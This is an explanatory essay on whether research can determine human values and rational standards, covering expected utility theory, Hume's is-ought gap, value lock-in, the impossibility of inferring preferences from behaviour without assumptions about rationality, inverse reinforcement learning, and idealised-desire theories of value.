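# Can research determine human values and the right standard of rationality, and can one mind hold several models of rational choice?

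## The questions and the concepts they need

In philosophy, value theory is the study of what is good or worth pursuing, and decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its wants and beliefs. Psychologists and economists study the same subjects by observing what people choose. Three questions recur throughout this work. Which values should guide the long-term future of civilisation? What does rationality mean for an agent with limited time, memory, information and computing power? Can one mind use several models of rational choice and learn new ones?

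These questions depend on each other. Suppose a student goes to a party the night before an exam. An observer who thinks she is rational will conclude that she values the party more than the grade, while one who thinks she is weak-willed will conclude that she values the grade more and made a mistake. To infer her values from her choice, the observers need a view of how rational she is, and to judge her rationality, they need a view of what she wants. *Judgment and decision making* (Fischhoff, 2010) includes the second dependence in its definition of normative analysis, which identifies the best courses of action "given decision makers' values". Inferring her values is even harder if she follows one rule for evenings out and another for her career, because then no single account of her rationality will fit everything she does.

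### Preference, credence and utility

A value is something that a person or group considers good or worth pursuing. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A person's preferences can conflict with their values, as when a smoker who values health more than tobacco still prefers to light a cigarette tonight. Many economists define preference by choice alone, so that a person prefers x to y if she took x when she could have had y. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma writes that philosophers usually reject this definition because it doesn't allow for people choosing against their own preferences, and because it means that preferences can't explain choices.

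Thoma's main example is the decision whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. The would-be sailor does not know if her boat is seaworthy. Her credence that it is, meaning her degree of belief expressed as a probability, is 50%. Her utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes she prefers get higher numbers: 200 for a year on a sound boat, 20 for a year on a boat with storm damage, 100 for life as usual in her home town. Both options count as gambles, though staying at home has the same prize whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

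Boat: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110

Home: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, so she should sail. If her credence in the boat were 40%, the expected utility of sailing would be only 92, and she should stay.

Suppose a neighbour sees her stay at home. Perhaps she doubts the boat. Perhaps she trusts it as before but cares less for sailing, and a utility of 160 for the good year would lower the boat's expected utility to 90. Or perhaps she got her sums wrong. The philosopher Donald Davidson called the attempt to infer beliefs and desires from actions "radical interpretation", and he held that it can succeed only if the interpreter assumes that the agent's attitudes fit together rationally. Thoma reports that David Lewis then showed that expected utility theory captures the fit Davidson had in mind. There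 is a formal proof that, without some such assumption, behaviour does not determine an agent's goals.

Doubling every utility in the example and adding 50 gives the boat a score of 270 and home 250, but changes nothing about the sailor. So it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another on this scale. Only the ranking of gambles and the ratios between differences in utility stay fixed. Philosophers also disagree about what, if anything, the numbers measure. Those whom Thoma calls realists think utility is a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire. Constructivists think it is a convenient summary of preferences, and that a person whose preferences are disorderly enough has no utility function, not even a hidden one.

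Preferences are usually considered orderly if they satisfy a short list of axioms. They are *complete* if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. They satisfy *independence* if the part that two gambles share makes no difference to how she ranks them. For example, if she likes a trip to Rome at least as much as a trip to Oslo, she should like a coin toss between Rome and a new bicycle at least as much as a coin toss between Oslo and the same bicycle. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy these axioms, together with a technical continuity condition, can be represented as maximising expected utility. Continuity roughly means that no option is infinitely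 better than another.

Real people often fail to meet the conditions. Thoma suggests that someone who has always lived in Germany may have no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming because the question has never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry distinguishes gaps that further knowledge or reflection would fill in exactly one way, gaps that a person could fill in several ways, and gaps that nobody can fill, as perhaps when someone must rank the death of one friend against the deaths of two acquaintances. The distinction matters for research into what people value because only the first kind of gap has a single answer to find. People's preferences can also violate transitivity. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between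 them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Defenders of the axiom reply with "money pumps", arguments that a trader could take all the savings of anyone with circular preferences. Critics have developed rival theories that weaken one axiom or another.

### Describing, judging and advising

Whether the coffee drinker shows that transitivity is a bad standard, or only that people fall short of a good one, depends on what the standard is for. In their 1988 chapter *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky divided the study of choice into three kinds of work. Descriptive work studies how people actually think and choose, and is judged by whether its models match observed choices. Normative work studies how an idealised, rational person would choose, and is judged by whether the idealisation is acceptable. Prescriptive work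 studies what would help real people choose better, and is judged by whether they make better decisions with its advice than without it.

They illustrate the division with an experiment by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, who asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment, 70 are alive after one year and 38 after five. With treatment B, the figures are 100, 79 and 26. The share of subjects who chose B was 37% when the experimenters gave these figures as survival rates and 61% when they gave them as death rates.

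That shift is a descriptive finding. On the usual normative view it should not happen, because the two groups had the same information. The prescriptive problem is how a doctor should present the figures to a patient. Presenting both versions together does not solve it, because subjects who saw both chose much like those who saw only deaths. Most people who learned that their choices were inconsistent wanted to change something but did not know which choice to change. This matters for the study of values, because if a patient's two choices conflict and she cannot say which was the mistake, an observer has no obvious grounds for calling either one her real preference.

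Good advice on making decisions can differ from the standard that defines a rational one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry gives the example of arithmetic, where Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum, but nobody would teach children to add by giving them the axioms. Thoma points out that expected utility theory could likewise be the right test of whether an action was rational and still be a poor guide to action, if most people calculate badly and do better with simple rules of thumb. Bell and colleagues favoured expected utility as an aid to decisions, but admitted that they could cite no comparison between people trained in the method and a control group, only some laboratory data that sceptics would not find very convincing.

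### Facts, values and what research could determine

David Hume gave a famous early version of the distinction between description and evaluation in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph from his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then move without notice to what ought and ought not to be. He wrote that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers owe the reader an explanation of how it could follow from statements so unlike it.

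Scholars still argue about what Hume meant. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* entry sets out, no conclusion about what is good or right follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare called this "Hume's Law". Others read the passage as making a more modest claim, that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to first discover virtue and vice and cannot do so by reasoning alone. On this reading, someone who already has moral concepts may draw moral conclusions from facts. Even on the strict reading, facts can matter. Suppose a survey established that nearly everyone on Earth wants their grandchildren to be free. It would not follow that the future ought to contain free people. The survey becomes relevant if we add the premise that the future ought to go as people want, but that premise does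 not come from the survey. Similarly, how often people choose transitively does not determine whether rationality requires them to.

Hume also denied that reason can judge a person's ultimate ends, as opposed to her means of achieving them. Most decision theorists set the issue aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that covers how attitudes fit together but leaves open which desires are appropriate. A person could satisfy every axiom and still want terrible things. So even if one theory of rational choice were shown to be correct, the question about values would remain largely unanswered.

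Determining values, or the right standard of rationality, through research could mean measuring them. On this view, the values already exist in a person's desires or dispositions, and researchers detect them through choices, interviews or brain scans. Realists about utility can think of their subject this way. Determining values could also mean deriving them by argument. Samuel Clarke and other moral rationalists of Hume's period held that moral principles are requirements of reason. If they are, careful thought could establish them much as it establishes a theorem, whatever anyone wants.

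The remaining possibility is construction, in which a procedure produces an answer that did not exist beforehand. Bell and colleagues took this view of utilities. They called it a "Platonic myth" that a person's probabilities and utilities already exist inside her, and thought that she and an adviser have to build them bit by bit, checking simple choices and repairing the inconsistencies. In their example, a Mr Johnson cannot decide between A and C. An analyst invents an option B such that Johnson comfortably prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity he chooses A. Bell and colleagues recognized the danger that the same method might have led him to choose C if the analyst had invented another option, D, such that he preferred C to D and D to A.

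Hume's gap affects all of these, but at different points. Someone who measures a value still has to explain why it should guide anyone's action. A philosopher who derives one needs at least one premise about what ought to be, or an account of how reason can do without such a premise. If different procedures construct different values, preferring one of those values requires a reason that doesn't come from the procedures themselves.

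### Ideal agents and limited ones

Expected utility theory describes an ideal agent with consistent preferences and credences and unlimited computing power. The agent is also logically omniscient: it knows everything that follows from what it knows. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

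Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wanted a concept of rationality that suits the information and computing power organisms actually have. He observed that calculating the best move in chess exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He proposed satisficing, which means going through the options and choosing the first one that is good enough. It is still disputed whether such a rule is a second-best substitute for maximising or is itself what rationality requires of a limited agent. The theory of resource rationality, on which an agent should make the best use of its limited time and computing power, is one attempt to settle the dispute.

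A decision model is any rule or theory for choosing an option in a given situation. Satisficing and expected utility theory are both examples, and a person may well use more than one. She might satisfice when looking for a parking space, calculate when buying insurance, and later judge both choices by a standard she used for neither. Bell and colleagues went further, starting from the premise that people have "divided minds", so that even one person's decision is a compromise among different selves. If that is right, the question of what she prefers may have no answer until someone specifies which self or model counts.

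### Why the long-term future raises the stakes

Societies have always been able to revise their values, if slowly, so each generation could correct the mistakes of the last. Lock-in would end that, because it is an event after which the values guiding a civilisation can hardly change. The philosopher William MacAskill compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post that quotes him, describes three of his claims as contentious: that society is now relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history runs from early plasticity to later rigidity.

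MacAskill gives a more careful account in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He borrows a definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values, and afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. He concedes that the definition is imprecise, since nobody can say exactly how large a drop in uncertainty is enough. Lock-in also doesn't require change to be impossible, because rulers who could change their minds but never will would have the same effect.

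One objection is that the effects of present choices will fade, as the effects of nearly everything in history have. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that a long unsettled period can end, but not that this one will. His main argument starts from the reasons rulers have failed to permanently shape the future: they die, they cannot determine what their successors will value, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. He thinks technology could remove each of these limits, for instance through advanced AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely. He is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly through something other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

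## What behaviour can reveal about a person's values

Researchers who want to measure values usually start from what people do. Economists call the preferences they infer this way "revealed" preferences. Computer scientists use a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Both fields usually assume that the person chooses well, except perhaps for random slips, but many mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about someone's values without assuming anything about how rational that person is.

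### The planner and the reward function

They model a person as two parts. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner p takes a reward function and turns it into a policy, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. Her skill at getting what she wants belongs to the planner, and so do her biases, her forgetfulness and her short-sightedness. If π is her actual policy, a planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour when

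p(R) = π

The observer in this model knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, and he knows how the world responds to each action. He can already predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. His only remaining task is to work out which of the compatible pairs is hers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the given policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, the student who went to a party before her exam could want only to count blades of grass, if her planner leads to the party from every reward function. Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy will do so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction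 on the reward function and hardly any on the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. The scale of utility is arbitrary, for example, and some other ambiguities shrink when the observer sees a rational person act in more environments. More environments cannot remove the ambiguity between a person's values and her rationality, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

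### Cake and fruit

A small example puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a woman takes cake over fruit on 73 of 100 evenings. A common model of imperfect choice, known as the logit or Boltzmann rule, gives the probability of cake as

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d, the reward function, is how much more she values cake than fruit, and b, the planner, is how reliably she chooses what she values. At b = 0 she picks at random, and when b is large she almost always chooses the option she values more. Choosing cake on 73% of evenings means that b × d is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1. More evenings of data would make the estimate of b × d more precise but would never give b and d separately.

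| b | d | b × d | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | She values cake more and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | She values cake more by a wider margin but chooses less reliably |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | She values fruit more and tends to take what she values less |

The difference between d = 1 and d = 2 may be harmless, because utility has no natural unit, but it matters when an observer compares people. A friend who takes cake on 88 evenings has a b × d of about 2, which may mean that he cares more about cake or that he dithers less. A negative d is far more serious, because no change of units turns a liking for cake into a liking for fruit.

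Temptation is an ordinary reason for someone to reliably pick what she values less. Suppose it adds a fixed pull t towards anything sweet, so that the woman's choices depend on b × (d + t). With b = 1, d = −1 and t = 2, she again takes cake 73% of the time. She values fruit more but is failing to keep to a diet, and her choices over a hundred evenings look exactly like those of a woman who loves cake.

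### How badly a helper could go wrong

Suppose someone has to choose the woman's desserts without knowing what she values. His regret is how much less value she gets from his policy than she would from the best possible one. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that if nothing limits how far the observed rewards can differ from the true ones, every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to an unknown planner.

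Suppose her reward function is the one for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, with values M and m. If the helper's policy has value V, his regret is M − V. If she wants exactly the opposite, every value changes sign, so the best she could get is −m, his policy gives her −V, and his regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half the maximum. If he serves cake and fruit on alternate evenings, his regret is exactly half the maximum whichever she prefers, and no other policy guarantees less.

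This bound applies to the worst case. A helper who thinks she is a hundred times more likely to love cake than fruit can expect to do much better. But her behaviour in the evenings is equally probable under both accounts, so his confidence has to come from a prior view about how people plan.

### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

We can normally get around results like this by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, but we trust doubling because it is among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy perfectly but are useless as accounts of what someone wants.

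One pair consists of an indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever reward function it receives, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The woman then wants nothing and eats cake automatically. Another uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function copied from her behaviour, with 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. That makes her perfectly rational, and everything she does, including knocking over a vase, is what she wanted to do. The last uses an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, and the negative of the copied reward function, so everything she does is a mistake.

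All three are simple because they can be built from the shortest program for a compatible pair. Running that program's planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the useless pairs. Each useless pair is therefore at most those few lines longer than the simplest compatible pair. A similar trick reverses the values attributed to a person. If R is replaced with −R and the planner flips the sign back before it starts work, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but the reward function is now the opposite of what it was.

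The theorem that any reward function fits, the regret bound and the compatibility of the three pairs hold unconditionally, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove the simplicity results only for languages they call "c-reasonable", in which the conversions just described lengthen a program by at most c. How small c should be is a matter of intuition, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

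*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also conjectures that the pair people would accept as the right account of a person is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to contain so much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. One of the NIPS 2018 referees objected that the submitted version relied on a strong assumption about this complexity and put no upper limit on a crucial constant. The referee raised the score after the authors replied, but still credited the regret theorem to Everitt and colleagues and considered the argument about simplicity the new contribution.

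The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A true account could be enormously complex and still be the shortest program that generates the person's behaviour, if the behaviour really does come from wants and a way of pursuing them. Physicists trust simplicity even though the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are also complex and could be replaced with a bare list of everything that happens. Small differences in length also matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If reversing the signs took ten bits, the reversed account would be about a thousand times less probable. The proofs allow this, since they limit the difference in length between an account and its reverse but don't establish which is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann have established that simplicity need not lead to the true values. It is plausible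 but unproved that simplicity will lead away from them. It is also far from obvious that the shortest program for a human brain would divide neatly into wants and planning. If it had twenty components, someone would still have to judge which of them counted as wants.

The ambiguity matters because two accounts of someone's preferences can make the same predictions but lead anyone acting on her behalf to do different things. For comparison, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Nobody needs to choose between those two theories, since their predictions are identical. In a comment on the post, a reader describes an observer who decides that a man's coffee drinking is a lapse and that he would rather do without it. Another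 observer could decide that the lapse is his failure to take heroin, since he would want it once he had tried it.

Other measures of simplicity do little better. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner still does well, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. So do the other two useless pairs, if planners can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as one that describes a woman as indifferent to everything on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

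### The assumptions people share

If a man searches the house for glasses he is already wearing, people conclude that he has made a mistake, not that he enjoys searching. People often agree when they judge what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation cannot supply them. They hope that a small set will be enough to infer the rest from data, and Armstrong later proposed a method for synthesising a person's preferences that relies on such assumptions.

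The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a pair of gambles on which many violate the independence axiom, and found that they disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions in a survey can also change the values people report. An account of someone's values and mistakes therefore partly reflects whoever produced it, and even an account that everyone agrees on may rest on a shared mistake.

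Evidence about how a person thinks could help where behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose hand beats anything her opponent Bob could hold except four tens. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the line of code before the decision refers to the cards or to Bob's behaviour. That works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a human brain has no labels. With a real Alice, we would look at how she plays other games, but we would again be relying on normative assumptions about her.

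### What economists add

Economists have faced a version of this problem for decades. In the field of dynamic discrete choice, they infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when people replace their cars. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and its counterpart in computer science, inverse reinforcement learning, and find that the two use nearly the same mathematics. Both typically assume that the decision-maker plans in a known way, by maximising expected reward over time. Economists attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to influences that only the person choosing can observe.

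Even if we know the planner, behaviour does not determine the reward function. Suppose Ana goes to the gym most days. Each visit reduces her enjoyment by 1 unit but makes her fit the next day, which is worth 3 units to her. She values tomorrow's enjoyment 0.9 times as much as today's, so going beats staying at home by 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. Beth gets 1.7 units from the exercise itself and does not care about being fit. If both women follow the logit rule with the same b, they will go equally often. But if someone invented a pill that kept people fit, Ana would lose her reason to go, while Beth would keep going as before.

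The general rule is that an observer can pick any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and change the rewards as follows without changing behaviour:

new reward = old reward + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h of the present situation

Here β is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The additions cancel over any course of action, except for an initial term that is the same for every plan. Setting h to 3 for being fit and 0 for being unfit turns Ana's rewards into Beth's. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result as a theorem and stresses that the ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are.

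Economists add restrictions so that they can infer rewards from behaviour. They may assume that the reward function has a known mathematical form, that they know the discount factor, or that people's beliefs about the future match the real probabilities. They often choose an "anchor" action and treat its reward as known in every situation. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are thirty rewards to find, but the action probabilities give only twenty independent numbers. Knowing the reward of one action in each situation removes the ten extra unknowns.

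Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If an economist assumes that a day at home is worth zero whether one is fit or not, they will conclude that Ana has the same values as Beth. The model will fit her past behaviour perfectly but wrongly predict what she does when the pill arrives. A perfect fit is easy to get, because an analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about the standard model in computer science, which can rationalise any behaviour that gives every action some chance. If people do not choose as the model assumes, the inferred reward function may not be theirs.

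For some purposes this hardly matters. One group used car ownership data to calculate that Denmark could make its citizens happier, raise more revenue and emit less carbon dioxide by lowering its tax on new cars and raising its petrol tax. Google inferred a route preference function from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust also report proofs that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. This is less likely to hold for predictions about life under very different conditions, which someone planning for the distant future would need.

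Observing people in more than one environment also helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The pill is a second environment of this kind. But the proof assumes a known planner. If Ana kept going to the gym after taking the pill, an observer who allowed for force of habit could not conclude that she enjoyed going. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that when people choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, different fixed biases can lead to the same record of actions. An observer would have to intervene to tell these biases apart. It is still an open problem whether passive observation could identify a bias that changes with the person's beliefs.

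### Recent results on what can be recovered

People often do not yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can learn by watching someone find out, such as a film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In one version, they assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best for her, but no method can guarantee more. To prove this, they consider someone who picks the same option every time, who may love it and care nothing for the rest or may like all the options equally.

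In the other version, she follows the logit rule, her estimates of the rewards approach the truth, and the observer knows b. He can then recover all the rewards from how often she takes each option, once he fixes their sum. With the sum at zero and b = 1, the 73 evenings of cake give cake a value of about 0.5 and fruit about −0.5. With b = 0.5, these values double. If the errors in her estimates shrink quickly enough, his average error also shrinks over more evenings. The method depends on her sometimes choosing options she likes less, because if she always chose her favourite, her choices would not show how the other options compare. The observer must also know b, and b must be positive, but the cake data could not establish either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the logit rule does not capture the bounded rationality of real people.

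Another approach is to test many possible utility functions against varied choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used games in which one player picks between two ways of giving points to herself and a passive partner. In the more familiar game, where a player divides a fixed sum, each point she gives away narrows the gap between the players by two, so generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues instead drew all the payoffs at random from 1 to 5, and had 73 students alternate between choosing and predicting each other's choices. Of 526 candidate utility functions, the one that fit best had seven parameters. It indicated that most people care about a stranger's payoff but give their own about nine times as much weight. It also indicated that they mind being ahead of the other player more than being behind, which is the opposite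 of what earlier work had found.

The study shows how much an inferred motive depends on the terms in the equation. If a utility function has no term for generosity, concern for others shows up as dislike of inequality. The researchers tested their method on simulated players and found that it identified the correct function once each player had made more than 76 choices. The method therefore works if people follow one of the 526 functions with logit errors, but the simulation cannot establish whether people do. Before they had seen each other choose, the students expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, the reverse of what the fitted choices indicated. If the model is right, the students shared a mistaken view of each other's motives, which is relevant to the argument from shared assumptions.

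Most of what people care about never shows up in their choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin surely values, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that we infer values from other values in this way. On his account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −10 and being well a value of 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu would fall from 3 to 1, so being vaccinated is worth 2 to her, even if she attaches no value to it in itself.

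This extends to unprecedented events, since we can know that people would hate a new kind of catastrophe before anyone has lived through it. Inference in the other direction is harder. De Font-Reaulx infers from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid the flu, but she might have been vaccinated to please her employer, just as Ana might have gone to the gym for pleasure. To use the method, we need to know Miriam's beliefs and some of her values, and we have to learn those initial values in some other way. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether someone who wants to serve a man's values should help him smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it is harmless.

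### The reasons behind a choice

A utility function can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think this makes preferences the wrong thing to measure. When someone puts a career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A record of preferences lumps values together with impulse purchases, addictions and passing fads, so a company whose users scroll compulsively can claim to be giving them what they want. Preferences also leave out people's arguments. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits on harmful speech for the sake of human dignity. Each group could answer the other's reasons, but a list of preferences would show only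 their opposite rankings.

Economists and philosophers have tried to refine preferences, for example by ignoring choices people make under the influence of addiction or correcting for known biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that such corrections bring in judgements from outside the theory of preference. Someone has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and what counts as full information. Even deciding which questions to ask requires a view of what values are, since a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already know which dilemmas would test it.

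Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would represent the reasons behind a choice and its social setting, and would separate lasting values from passing wants. A thick model would restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without specifying which values to hold. The proposal addresses the complaint that a ranking leaves out reasons, but there is little evidence for it so far. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

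Thick models would also need normative assumptions. Edelman and colleagues want these models to identify what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, which again relies on people agreeing. They also want the models to distinguish a person who has reconsidered what matters to her from one whose values have merely drifted under pressure. Their test is whether she would endorse the change on reflection, but a record of her choices cannot show this if she has not yet reflected.

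## Values as what people would endorse after reflection

Many philosophers think that what a person would endorse after reflection determines her values. On their view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an improved version of her would value it. The improved version might have full information or unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this kind of improvement an idealisation.

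The word "because" is essential to the definition. Someone who thinks friendship is valuable whatever anyone's attitude to it can agree that a well-informed person would want friends, because she would see what is good about them. Subjectivists reverse the explanation and hold that friendship is good for her because she would want it. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, traces the dispute back to Plato's *Euthyphro* and describes subjectivists as people who think valuing comes first and creates value.

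Ordinary mistakes make the view attractive. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty man who stops wanting a drink once he learns that it is poison. Loeb also imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then finding out that the man is the defence lawyer and not the accused. In both cases the later attitude seems better, apparently because of the extra information.

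### From Firth's observer to Yudkowsky's extrapolation

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any "ideal observer" would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. The observer is also consistent and impartial, feels no particular passions, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth's theory is about right and wrong, and it relies on the attitudes of this hypothetical observer rather than those of any particular person.

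Richard Brandt was interested in what is good for one person, so he idealised that person's own desires. In 1979 he proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A fear of all dogs that began with one bite in childhood might not survive this. Nobody may use praise, blame or rewards to influence the result, because Brandt wanted only the facts to affect it.

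Peter Railton asked what a person's fully informed self would want her actual self to want. Norlin (1995) calls this better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor". Railton did not simply ask what the informed self would want, because that self may not need the same things as the actual person. For example, a tourist who knew every street in Lisbon would not want a map, but the actual tourist is lost and needs one.

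In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a future, very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would count everyone's wishes but act only where they agreed, so the proposal also depends on whether different people's wishes would converge. Unlike Railton, Yudkowsky idealises people's characters as well as their knowledge.

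For a single person, the argument behind such theories goes roughly like this:

1. What is good for a person depends on her own attitudes.
2. Her present attitudes can be mistaken, so her good depends on improved ones.
3. She could undergo the improvements and then compare the lives open to her.
4. The improvements would lead to one set of values and not to several.

It follows that what is good for her is whatever her improved self would want for her. Researchers could then discover her values, at least in principle, by working out what that self would want.

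### Whether her own attitudes determine her good

The idea that a person's good depends on her attitudes is most convincing in matters of taste. If she knows what chocolate and vanilla ice cream are like and prefers chocolate, that seems enough to make chocolate the better choice for her. Railton went further and thought that an idea of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to appeal to her at all, even when she was rational and aware. Sobel finds this persuasive but concedes that many reasonable opponents would reject it as a starting point, and he relies instead on a narrower claim about taste.

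Outside matters of taste, subjectivists have to account for people whom Sharon Street calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". One such person has reflected perfectly and still doesn't mind that he will be in agony next week. Another wants only to count blades of grass. Subjectivists can argue that these people would change their minds if they really understood their situation, or accept that the eccentrics are making no mistake.

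Morality is an even harder case for subjectivism, because a person's moral obligations don't seem to depend on what she wants. Sobel admits that the view is counter-intuitive here. He also doubts that perfect reasoning would make everyone moral, since immoral people seem mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent. This makes the argument less useful for choosing values for the long-term future, since those choices affect other people and involve much more than taste.

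### Why correct the attitudes at all

If a person's attitudes create value, it is not obvious why anyone should correct them before counting them. The philosopher David Enoch compares correcting them to changing the battery in a watch. We change the battery because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to improve the watch. Enoch thinks subjectivists, who hold that attitudes create value, face a similar problem. They can explain why actual desires should count, but relying on those desires gives absurd results, as when someone wants to drink petrol that he believes is gin. If they switch to idealised desires, they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit answers they already believe on other grounds.

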